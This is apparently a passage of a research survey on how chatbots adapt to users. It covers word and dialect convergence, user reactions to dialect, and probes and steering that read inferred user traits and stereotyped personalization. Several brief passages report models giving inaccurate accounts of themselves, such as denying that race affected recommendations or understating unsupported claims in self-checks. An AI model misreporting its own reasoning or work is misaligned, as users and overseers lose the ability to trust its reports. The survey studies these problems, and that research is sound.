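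GPT-5 therefore shared more words with its partner than people did, but apparently adapted to the partner much less. The players were two copies of one model, and nothing in the game rewarded them for being brief. A 2026 study of a similar game, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found instead that pairs of models do learn to settle on shared wording, as pairs of people do, but mixed pairs do not.

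The most likely explanation for ChatGPT's noun matching is that the model stays on topic and writes at length, and also copies some of the user's nouns. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. The function-word scores are better evidence of a change in style, but they could also rise without one, because a long message contains more kinds of function word and may get a longer reply.

### Newer models

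Blevins analysed ChatGPT conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and later training could have changed how closely models follow their users. A later model, GPT-4o, still adapted when Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) tested it in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*. They told two GPT-4o agents to start a conversation in different styles, and the agents' grammar became more alike as they talked.

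*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) studied 1,319 English conversations between GPT-4o and its users, also from WildChat. It compared the function words in each message with those in the partner's previous message and in a random message from another conversation. The model's use of function words became more like the user's almost at once, then stayed about as similar. Users changed more slowly, and only in their pronouns.

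When models adapt may explain a result that seems to contradict these. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, measured how complex each speaker's sentences were, for example by the distance between words that depend on each other. In several collections of human conversation, the gap between the two speakers narrowed as they talked. In 7,850 English conversations with various chatbots, it narrowed no more often than when the researchers shuffled the turns into random order. If a model adapts mostly in its first reply, the gap has little room to narrow afterwards. Wang and colleagues did find growing similarity in the speakers' overall patterns across four measures, but that is harder to interpret because one speaker's longer sentences can count as a match for the other's more deeply nested ones.

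GPT-5 shows less convergence in the one comparison that includes it alongside other models. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. For eight classes of function word, it tested whether a speaker's usage was closer to what was typical of the partner's role than of the speaker's own. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families moved towards the partner on six or seven of the eight. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did so on about four, which shows no clear tendency. These were role-plays between copies of a model, so GPT-5 may still converge more with real users, but the older ChatGPT figures are a poor guide to current models.

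Strong matching could do harm in some conversations even if it is harmless in most. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces* compared AI replies to posts about suicidal thoughts with replies from other members of the online community. The AI replies matched the posts' mix of function words more closely than the community's replies did, averaging .97 on a scale where 1 is identical. Such matching can make support feel more personal, but *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists it among the possible reasons why some people develop delusions while using chatbots, since a reply in the user's own words may seem to confirm what they believe. None of the convergence studies tested this hypothesis.

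### Copying words but missing a style

In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write like the community an author belongs to, which is different from matching a single message. They collected Reddit posts and YouTube video captions from communities of lower and higher socioeconomic status (roughly, their income, education and occupation). They gave GPT-5 and three smaller models the first 25 words of each text, asked for the rest, and compared each completion with the original on 94 measures of style.

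On Reddit, 31 of the 94 measures differed significantly between the two groups of people. The models reproduced some of these differences but missed many others. For instance, people in the lower-status communities used more pronouns and adverbs, and so did the models when responding to them. But people in the higher-status communities used longer words, while the models used words of about the same length for both groups. Asking the models to keep the same "style, tone, and diction" made little difference.

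When told the writer's status, all four models exaggerated the difference in word length, using shorter words than the real lower-status writers and longer words than the real higher-status ones. Some changes went in the wrong direction. Mistral and Qwen wrote more when told that the writer had high status, although the real higher-status writers were briefer. This resembles overaccommodation, since the models' output appears to have reflected a general idea of the group rather than the writer's own text.

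The gap between the communities was small. The lower-status posts averaged 74.0 for reading ease and the higher-status ones 72.5, so a 25-word opening may have given a model little evidence of the difference. Longer openings of up to 80 words hardly helped, although Bassignana and colleagues tried them with only one model, Gemma. With 80 words, Gemma came closer to the higher-status writers than to the lower-status ones. The researchers also had to infer status from topics, such as budgeting for lower status and golf or sailing for higher status, which could misclassify some writers.

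These results are compatible with strong convergence, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Suppose a user writes, "They cut my benefits and I can't make rent." A model might reply, "A reduction in benefits can create significant difficulty in meeting rent obligations." This reply repeats "benefits" and "rent", which would raise its noun score, but it is far more formal than the user's message. A community's style depends on how often its members use many features across many texts, and a single message contains only a few of those features.

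The convergence formula also subtracts the model's usual rate, so the score leaves out any constant difference between the model and its users. If a formal construction appears in 80 percent of a model's replies, and in 90 percent of its replies to messages containing that construction, the model scores .10 for convergence. The score would be the same if only 20 percent of users' messages contained the construction, even though the model would be writing far more formally than its users and in much the same way to all of them.

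*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* analyzed 148,484 conversations between users and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong. It found that the user and the AI converged in meaning in about 77 percent of cases but diverged in language in about 57 percent.

Newer models also often fail to imitate a style when instructed to. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) asked several models to write like particular people. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 percent of attempts, Claude Opus in 2.5 percent, and GPT 5.2 in none.

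### When instructions conflict with the user

Chatbots often run with a system prompt, which is instructions that a product's developer gives the model before the user types anything. These instructions may describe the expected user, and the description can be wrong. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher tested whether a model would then rely on the description or on what the user said. Another AI played the user and gave only indirect clues, such as mentioning a pension to a model that had been told to expect a child.

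Llama 3.3 70B mostly kept following its instructions, treating the user as a beginner even after many turns. DeepSeek v4 Pro, a newer model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, followed its instructions less consistently. In one conversation, it was instructed to act as a helper for young children, but the user wanted to discuss household finances and maternity leave. The model identified the user as an adult in its reasoning but still explained investments through child-friendly comparisons. In another, it identified that a supposed beginner in English was writing complex messages but still used simple words itself. It was more likely to stop following its instructions when they understated the user's expertise.

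Even that may not have been adaptation to the person, because users with more expertise tended to ask for more advanced information, and a model that supplies it is only answering the request. The AI that scored the conversations sometimes counted such replies to direct requests as adaptation. With 16 scenarios for Llama and only seven completed by DeepSeek, the experiment is too small to show how often instructions override adaptation, but it shows that they can, even when the model has noted the mismatch in its reasoning. The ChatGPT convergence scores may therefore not apply to a product whose developer has already told the model who its users are.

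## Do users want a model to speak their dialect?

Copying a user's dialect is more delicate than repeating their vocabulary, because a dialect belongs to a place or social group that the chatbot isn't part of. Much of the research on users' reactions concerns African American English, which many Black Americans grow up speaking. It has its own grammar, which lets speakers leave out "is", as in "this jacket machine washable?" In most tests, its speakers have preferred chatbots that write Standard English, the variety people expect in schools and offices. A chatbot that understands only Standard English can still serve them poorly.

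### How models answer dialect

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, on Standard American English, Standard British English and eight other varieties: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They gave it about 50 informal messages in each variety and counted ten of each variety's distinctive features in the messages and the replies. One Kenyan feature was leaving out "a", as in "All I wish you is happy stay".

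Replies to messages in Standard American English had 78 percent as many of that dialect's features as the messages did, and replies to Standard British English had 72 percent as many. The figure was 16 percent for Indian English, 13 for Nigerian, 10 for Kenyan, and between 2 and 4 for the other five. The high British figure doesn't show that the model was adapting to British users, because eight of the nine British features that carried over into the replies are also normal in American English, and the model would probably have used them anyway. British spelling appeared in 45 percent of the British messages but only about 5 percent of the replies.

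Current chatbots match some varieties more than others. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests in Standard English and several other varieties, then measured how much of the difference between two versions of a request carried over to the replies, ignoring phrases copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they did not differ. Across five deployed chatbots, African American English scored at most .009, British spelling between .089 and .207, and Nigerian Pidgin between .116 and .502.

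The near-zero score for African American English does not seem to come from a lack of ability. When Kou and colleagues told one open model to reply in the user's dialect, it used features of African American English at 57 percent of the rate in authentic text, up from 1 percent by default.

Training may contribute to the difference between varieties. In preference training, a model learns to favour one of two replies. Kou and colleagues compared ten series of open models before and after this stage, adjusting for how likely each reply already was. In all ten, the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. This could reflect the prestige of the varieties, but matching the latter two also involved grammar and vocabulary, which may be harder to match than spelling. *The Dialect Tax* (2026)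 also reports dialect biases throughout the development of open models, but did not test commercial ones.

### When Standard English replies fall short

Fleisig and colleagues also asked at least 11 native speakers of each variety to rate replies on five-point scales. When GPT-3.5 was not told to imitate the user, speakers of the eight non-standard varieties rated its replies 19 percent more stereotyping, 25 percent more demeaning and 15 percent more condescending than speakers of the two standard varieties did. They rated the model's understanding of the message 9 percent lower. Speakers of African American English were an exception on stereotyping, which they rated no worse than speakers of the standard varieties did.

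Some of these gaps may have other causes. Each variety had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently, and the messages came from varied sources, such as personal letters, Reddit posts and texts. Still, the ratings suggest that a model can seem condescending even when it doesn't try to write in the user's dialect.

A reply in Standard English is also of little use if the model misunderstood the question. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) sets out five steps for testing this. An auditor chooses a chatbot, collects questions its users would realistically ask, rewrites them in different dialects, gives the chatbot every version, and compares the quality of the answers.

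Earlier audits had often relied on old tweets and hypothetical decisions, such as what criminal sentence to give the person who wrote a tweet. Harvey and colleagues found that one widely used set of tweets was a poor basis for comparison because the people who translated its African American English into Standard English had often removed swear words and made the text more formal. Either change could affect a model's response.

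They tried their method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using Amazon's published example questions. Software rewrote each question in five dialects, and the researchers also removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, giving 720 prompts in all. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the Standard English originals, and typing errors made the results worse.

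Much of the trouble came from leaving out the word "is". When a question about a specific product included it, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases. When the same kind of question left it out, Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases, searching for other products instead of answering. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the grammar almost certainly caused the failures. It is less clear how often real customers had this problem, because they may not write the way the software does, and Amazon may have fixed it since.

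Users can get around such a failure by rewriting their question in Standard English, but then they are adapting to the model. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) describes this as pressure to "digitally code switch" and argues that it reinforces the idea that some ways of speaking are less legitimate. Users do this to get an answer rather than to win approval. For example, a customer who adds "is" to a question for Rufus only wants to know whether the jacket can be washed.

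### When the model uses the dialect

Telling a model to imitate the user did not solve the problems Fleisig and colleagues had found. When they asked GPT-3.5 to match the style and tone of each message, ratings across the ten varieties fell by 6 percent for comprehension and rose by 9 percent for stereotyping. Speakers rated GPT-4's imitations as warmer than GPT-3.5's and better at comprehension, but also as 18 percent more stereotyping. The increase in stereotyping was larger for the two standard varieties than for the others, so GPT-4 apparently caricatured Americans and Britons too. One speaker of Singaporean English called some "super exaggerated Singlish" slightly cringeworthy, but a Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT responded "like people like me".

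*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dialect affects what users do as well as what they think. The study included 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, a sociolect of LGBTQ+ communities. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated chatbot offered to help, in Standard English for one video and in the participant's sociolect for the other. Before seeing the chatbot's answer, participants chose whether to use it or work out their own, so only the wording of the offer could influence their choice.

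The table shows which version did better among the roughly 400 people in each group who noticed the difference in language. The numbers are effect sizes in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (how often they used its answer) | Standard, 0.12 | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard, 0.19 | No significant difference |
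| Satisfaction | Standard, 0.20 | No significant difference |
| Less frustration | Standard, 0.21 | Standard, 0.25 |
| Feeling of connection | No significant difference | Slang, 0.23 |
| Overall preference | Standard, 0.44 | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract suggests that both groups relied more on the Standard English version, but the gap among Queer slang speakers could be due to chance (p = .09). Among African American English speakers, the effects on reliance and trust were real but modest. Their preference for Standard English was clearer than either effect, so a person may dislike how a chatbot talks and still use its answer.

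For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 written dialogues from customer service, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship, and had three models rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy African American English. Twelve students who had grown up with the dialect rated the results. Standard English scored best on every measure, with large gaps for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Heavy dialect scored worst, and the researchers suspect that its reliance on respellings such as "dat" and "wit" made it seem exaggerated and offensive.

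The results were different for speech. Eight raters scored an African American voice reading Standard English higher than a standard American voice on most measures, including how similar the chatbot seemed to them. Adding a little dialect also made the chatbot seem warmer than the standard version, but heavy dialect again lowered the scores. These samples are very small, and the raters were judging other people's conversations.

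Finch and colleagues compared text with speech, but not different kinds of task. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about which dialect they wanted a model to use in different settings. Respondents tended to want mainstream American English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in African American English in informal ones. They also wanted to choose when a model should use it.

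### Why users object

One explanation is that models write dialect badly, and a clumsy imitation can sound like mockery. Participants in the study by Basoah and colleagues often complained about this. One wrote that "even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly", and another thought the African American English version sounded like a joke.

Developers could fix inaccurate dialect with better examples and more checking by native speakers, but inaccuracy is not the whole problem. When a model had suitable instructions and examples, 228 Black Americans who rated its output for Sandoval and colleagues found it about as authentic as transcripts of real speech. The survey respondents still tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings.

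*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) separated accuracy from suitability more directly. It asked linguists and other native speakers which grammatical features people use in their variety, and which of these a model should use. For some varieties, the annotators rejected up to 90 percent of the features in a standard linguistic atlas as unsuitable for a model. All the annotators agreed, for instance, that people say "like" as a filler but that a model should not write it.

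Other native speakers of six varieties, including Irish, Indian and Nigerian English, then compared two versions of a model's replies. One version used the grammar of ordinary users, and the other used only the features that annotators thought suited a model. The raters preferred the version limited to those features in 81 percent of pairs and the other in 4 percent. So they objected to a model using some features that they accepted from people. The comparison did not include replies in Standard American English, so it cannot show whether the raters wanted a model to use their dialect at all.

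Another explanation is that a model has no claim to the dialect, even if its imitation is accurate. Using a group's language without belonging to it can be a form of appropriation. One participant disliked the idea of AI using African American English, especially if its programmers were not Black. If this is the main objection, better imitation would not help, and developers should leave the dialect out unless a user asks for it.

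However, speakers of Queer slang had no overall preference between the two versions, even though a model has no more claim to Queer slang than to African American English. About a third of their comments expressed positive feelings about the slang version, and one participant enjoyed being called "diva". Basoah and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ because people usually learn African American English from their families as children and Queer slang later in life. The popularity of the African American voice also makes it harder to attribute users' preferences to a model's lack of claim to their identity, since a synthetic voice has no better claim than written text does.

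Users may also object to being typecast, or treated as typical members of a group. Basoah and colleagues asked their questions in Standard English, and Finch and colleagues left the user's lines in Standard English too. In one of Finch and colleagues' dialogues, a woman politely asks a motel about her husband's reservation, and the chatbot replies, "Baby girl, lemme run through these bookings one mo' time". The chatbots in both studies were therefore using a dialect because of the group the user was supposed to belong to, rather than to match anything the user had written, which is a form of overaccommodation. Most of the models Finch and colleagues tested also tended to sound like a young man, although the models' instructions described a middle-aged woman.

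This explanation fits Sandoval and colleagues' finding that users want a choice. It would mean designing models to respond to how someone writes or to an explicit request, and never to choose a dialect from a name or a profile. Detecting dialect automatically is also risky, because even the best of the 17 models that Oh and colleagues tested identified varieties correctly only about 70 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, recognised Canadian English in 33 percent of cases.

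Typecasting cannot explain everything, because GPT-3.5's imitations seemed more stereotyping even in reply to messages written in real dialect. Designers also cannot fully prevent users from seeing a stereotype. In *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions portrayed as members of a racial group, participants saw signs of race even in a chatbot instructed not to take race into account. A better test would give the same dialect reply to people who had asked for it, people who had written in the dialect, and people who had done neither.

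Expectations about how software should sound probably matter too. Some participants preferred Standard English because it sounded "like an actual AI". Another thought the chatbot that used African American English did not know how to speak proper English, a common prejudice about a dialect that has its own rules. Designers can respect a preference for Standard English while recognizing that it might not exist if people treated the dialects equally.

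None of these objections justifies a model misunderstanding dialect. Rufus could have handled a missing "is" and still answered in Standard English, and most of the speakers in these studies would probably have welcomed that.

Getting a model to use dialect only when it should is harder. Kou and colleagues trained a small open model to prefer replies with about as much dialect as the user's message over replies with none or far too much. They also trained it to keep using Standard English with people who wrote it. The model began to match dialect features that the training had not covered, and added almost none for users of Standard English. But the method had much less effect on a larger model. The small model also still used a dialect feature about once every 150 words when a user who had written in dialect added "Please answer in Standard English".

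## What models infer about a user and when they act on it

A chatbot that picks a dialect because of a user's name is relying on a link between the name and a group. Such a link doesn't always affect the answer. For example, a model's internal activity may show that a user is probably a teenager, even though the model gives the same advice it would give anyone else. An answer can also change because of a single word in the question, without the model inferring anything about the user. Researchers therefore test separately whether they can read a trait from a model's internal activity and whether that activity affects the answer.

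### Reading a trait and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. To read a trait from these numbers, researchers usually train a linear probe. For gender, they collect conversations in which they know the user's gender, run them through the model, and save the activations from one layer. They usually take the activations at the last word, because by then the model has processed everything before it. They then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups:

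score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score might mean male and a negative one female, and a score further from zero means a more confident prediction. Finally, the researchers test the probe on conversations they did not use to train it.

The weights also define a direction, and researchers can push the model along it while it generates an answer. This is called steering:

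new h = h + αw

α sets the strength of the push. The conversation stays the same, so any consistent change in the answer comes from the change in activations. Researchers often compare the result with that of an equally strong push in a random direction, because any large disturbance can alter what a model writes.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) used both methods on several open models. They had ChatGPT and Llama play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses, then trained probes on the conversations. They found directions for all four traits. Their gender probes also correctly identified the writer's gender for 89.5 percent of a set of Reddit comments by real people. On 120 requests, steering the models had the same effect on the answers as stating the trait in the prompt. As the researchers gradually steered the models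 toward a higher socioeconomic status for the user, the models suggested more expensive items.

In 2024, the same group built a dashboard that sits beside a chatbot and shows the chatbot's estimates of these four traits, updating them as the conversation continues. Users can also change an estimate, and the software steers the model to match. People who tried it liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. This is close to what supporters of user control want, but the dashboard covers only traits that someone has trained a probe for, and a wrong reading could mislead the user.

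### What a probe's accuracy shows

An accurate probe is weak evidence of a user model, meaning an internal representation of the person the model is talking to. The words of a conversation may already reveal the trait, and a program that only counted words could learn that someone who mentions homework is probably young. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the text predict the trait, and the ceiling is the best prediction possible from the full text:

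share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is .88, the ceiling .92 and the probe's score .90. The probe has recovered half of the range, but the range is so narrow that a small error could account for the result. Garg found that surface wording alone predicted the traits Chen and colleagues studied nearly as well as the probes did. The models may still have had a user model, but the probes' accuracy is weak evidence of one. The steering results are stronger evidence because they do not depend on accuracy.

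A probe might also pick up any mention of women rather than the user's own gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tried to rule this out by including other people, such as a poor woman's rich neighbour, in the messages used to train their probes. The probes still identified the user's gender, race and class almost perfectly in the three larger of the four open models. When a user mentioned only a job, the probes tended to give a more female reading for occupations with more women in the United States, with correlations of .79 to .87 in the larger models.

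### Stereotypes and implied cues

Many of the simulated users in Chen and colleagues' work conveyed their traits through stereotypes, which made it hard to separate stated cues from implied ones. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated them using 14,000 conversations built from templates. Some users stated their age, gender, race or social status, and others did not. They then talked about things such as food and hobbies that were either neutral, like bread, or associated with a group, like miso soup.

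The stereotyped items strongly affected some of the probe's readings. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probe classed users as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4 percent of neutral conversations. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 24.6 percent and zero. Direct questions such as "What is my race?" rarely revealed these inferences, as the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of their answers. Indirect requests sometimes did. When a user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation with stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

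Stating a trait reduced the effect of stereotypes but did not remove it. When users stated one gender but had interests stereotypical of another, the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Steering the models towards the stated group largely corrected this. For users who had not stated a trait, steering towards a "no information" reading made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. Replacing a model's estimate may be easier than removing it.

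Much smaller cues can also change what a model infers about a user. *What gives you away*, a 2026 experiment, tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on 520 pairs of messages that a researcher wrote to differ in one feature. A single emoji changed the inferred gender in 15 percent of the relevant pairs, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the inferred level of education, while switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect. Three other open models gave similar results.

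The emoji result partly reflects the probe's starting point. The probe gave a neutral message a 94 percent probability of coming from a man, so most readings could flip only from male to female. "As a dad of three" raised the probability to 99.6 percent and "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 50 percent, although the two phrases moved the underlying score by about the same amount. The probe rated "My husband and I" as slightly more likely to come from a man than "My wife and I", perhaps because it partly responds to any mention of a man.

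Ordinary chats usually contain weaker cues than these. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages with inserted cues. The probes scored at least .98 on similar messages but only about .4 on real chats. The users in the real chats were unidentified, so the researchers scored the probes against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Probes trained on real chats scored about .7, so the first probes had missed much of the information about users in the models' activations.

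Those estimates may be wrong about the actual person. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used real conversations with people who had described themselves in a survey. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess seven traits from each of 7,481 conversations. It did better than always guessing the largest group for gender and English proficiency, but not for the other five traits. Probes on two smaller models usually did slightly better than guessing.

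### From estimate to answer

The most detailed attempt to connect these internal differences with answers is Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. Implicit personalization means changing an answer because of traits the user never stated. The researchers wrote matched conversations with and without implied cues to race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. Each ended with a request for five films. They then measured how much the cue changed the activations:

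size of change = |h with cue − h without cue| / |h for the film request alone|

Tests of five open models covered nine kinds of cue, with 50 matched pairs for each. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed every model's film recommendations, while cues suggesting a White user changed none. Where recommendations changed, larger changes in activations usually accompanied larger changes in the films recommended, with correlations as high as .87. When a conversation suggested two traits, the recommendations changed by 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the separate effects.

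A correlation like this does not show that the activations caused the change, so Yan and colleagues also tried removing the direction linked to a trait:

new h = h − α(v · h)v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 completely removes the activations' component along v. In one test with Qwen3 8B, this kind of intervention reduced the share of films associated with the suggested race by about 13 percentage points, while using a random direction had almost no effect. The intervention often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes made Mistral's recommendations follow the cue more closely.

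However, the researchers got that result with α set to 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. That is more like steering the model the other way than removing a trait. The method was also imprecise. They tried to remove one of two suggested traits in 18 settings, and films associated with that trait became significantly less common in seven. Films associated with the other trait stayed as common as before in only three of those seven. Holmov and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama 3.1 8B. Their steering changed 78 percent of its answers about the target trait, but also 37 percent of its answers about other traits.

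Even a cleaner removal would not prove that the model had identified the user's race. A model might recommend films about Black culture because the user had just mentioned Kwanzaa, without inferring the user's race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of a cue's topic from the effect of the group it suggests, and they do not claim that the models first infer who the user is.

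In real conversations, the topic seems to affect a model's answers more than the user's demographic group does. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, medical care, benefits, law and politics to the end of people's earlier chats. The average salary that three open models recommended differed by at most $571 between any two groups, such as users of different ages or religions. The difference between individual conversations was as large as $20,000. Chats about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and chats about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. Most participants in one dataset started with a set prompt, so the topic often had little to do with who they were.

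This can disadvantage a group even if the model never estimates who belongs to it. Younger people talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Deleting a direction for age would not necessarily close that gap. The method can also miss unequal treatment because it compares people by their actual group. If a model misread many women as men and treated them accordingly, the average difference between women and men would shrink, even though the model was still treating people differently based on its estimate of their gender.

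These estimates can affect refusals as well as recommendations. Holmov and colleagues changed whether a model refused a harmful request by altering its internal estimate of the user's intentions, without changing the request itself.

### What commercial models do with an inference

Outside researchers cannot probe or steer most commercial models, so they have to study the answers. In August 2026, *What gives you away* tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 this way. All three had absorbed familiar stereotypes. When asked to invent characters, they tended to make surgeons men and nurses women. In their stories, a character named José earned about $42,000 a year and one named Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

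The researcher then invented two users who never stated their social class. One talked about Aspen and boarding school, and the other about double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about what salary to request, and the researcher asked the model to guess their current incomes only after it had answered. Gemini estimated that the first user earned $800,000 to $1 million and the second about $85,000. It had advised them to request about $147,500 and $145,000, respectively, so its income estimates differed roughly tenfold while its advice differed by about 2 percent. Claude behaved similarly. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate incomes but mentioned the cues.

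The results were different for book and travel requests. A cheerful book request with an emoji was more likely to get romance novels, while a blunt one was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. When asked afterwards, the model described the cheerful user as probably a woman. Travel suggestions emphasised safety and wellness more for users who seemed female, and included more adventure and nightlife for users who seemed male. The researcher concluded that these models use such inferences when the result looks like personalisation, but not when it would look like discrimination.

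The evidence for this is weak. The samples were small, with only 40 replies in a test of advice about chest symptoms, and the cues were confounded. For example, an emoji also makes a message more playful, which is a reason to suggest a lighter book to any user. Gemini guessed users' incomes after giving the salary advice, so it could estimate income when asked but may not have done so while answering the salary question. How much salary to request also depends mainly on the job, so there was little reason for the user's existing wealth to affect the advice.

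The division between serious advice and matters of taste also has exceptions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 refused over 98 percent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when its stored information about a user mentioned sports associated with men, it chose the stereotypically male job from a pair 82.7 percent of the time, and less often when the sports were associated with women. The model used the sports cue for career advice, though an interest in sport might make some jobs seem more suitable for reasons other than gender.

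### Profiles without evidence

A model can also make claims about a user without evidence. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts, such as a job and a hobby, about each of 150 invented people. The models then did six tasks for each person, from choosing a birthday present to describing their home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the facts supported each of the 143,616 claims in the answers. It accepted claims that could be inferred from the facts in one step of common sense, and it agreed with a human annotator on 95 percent of a sample.

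Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of claims were unsupported. On average, 31 percent of claims were invented, and about 11 percent relied on a stereotype, such as giving a software engineer a minimalist apartment. In descriptions of homes, 58 percent of claims were unsupported, compared with 27 percent in gift suggestions, which could draw on a stated hobby. A person asked to describe a stranger's home from three facts would also have to make things up, so these rates are weak evidence of how models answer ordinary questions. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to list what they could infer, the judge rejected less than 5 percent of the claims.

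The models also checked their own answers, but these checks were a poor way to compare models. Qwen3 8B classed 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the judge classed 49 percent as unsupported, the highest share. Kimi K2.5 classed 58 percent of its claims as unsupported, and the judge classed 43 percent. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, but with only 12 models this could be due to chance. Some models probably apply a stricter standard to themselves. For most models, the check was still fairly good at identifying which of their own answers had the most unsupported claims.

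Other self-reports are also unreliable, such as GPT-4o's denials that race had affected its recommendations. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) used probes because the models it studied gave inconsistent answers when asked for their impressions of users. Gemini's guesses about income may therefore not always match its internal estimates.

Users can see and delete a wrong claim in a dating profile, but the claim may do more harm if a product saves it for later conversations. In a small trial with two invented people, GPT-5.5's stored profiles grew from about 19 inferred traits to 125 over eight rounds. One profile still included an "urban professional lifestyle" after the person described visiting a big city for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier entries, which inflated the totals, but no model withdrew an inference in response to the user later contradicting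 it.

### Possible causes

The best-supported explanation for the associations is that models learn them by imitating human text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check this for OLMo 2, one of the models they tested, because its training data is public. They counted how often the text showed women or men in particular jobs and sports, and these shares correlated strongly with OLMo's gender readings (.80 for jobs and .78 for sports). Picking up clues about an author also helps a model predict text, because people's age, education and interests affect what they write next. This could explain why different companies' models respond to similar cues, but not why a model would use an inference for one question and not another.

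Training on human preferences may make models more responsive to users. If raters prefer answers that seem to suit the person asking, training will reward models for tailoring their answers, even when the tailoring rests on a stereotype. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* provides some indirect evidence that preference training makes models more responsive. In its controlled experiments, preference training increased how much weight models gave to the user's side of a conversation compared with their own, while training on step-by-step reasoning reduced it. The experiments measured the weight given to what users said and did not test whether preference training strengthens stereotypes about who they seem to be.

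Later training may also have taught models to block only some uses of an inference. This would explain why GPT-5 refused to give career advice "as a woman" but let a user's sports affect its choice of job. Developers can easily recognise the first request as a test of bias and train against it, but a mention of football in a stored profile looks harmless. If this is right, a model could pass tests that name a group and still treat users differently when the group is only implied.

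*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can have information without using it. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on factual questions changed with the stated identity. But probes could still distinguish true answers from false ones in its activations, so the facts seemed to be present even when the model answered incorrectly. The study tested knowledge of the world, not of the user, and did not trace the effect to any stage of training.

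The contrast between salary advice and book suggestions could also have a simpler cause. Salaries have a market rate, which limits how much the advice can vary, while almost any novel is a reasonable suggestion. Researchers could test this by giving the same questions and cues to versions of one model from before and after each stage of training. If salary advice varied with social class in the earlier versions but not in the later ones, training would be the likely reason. If it never varied with class, training had no such pattern to block. OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages, so outsiders could run this test on it, though its training may differ from commercial models' training.

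## Do stated education, origin or expertise change the facts users get?

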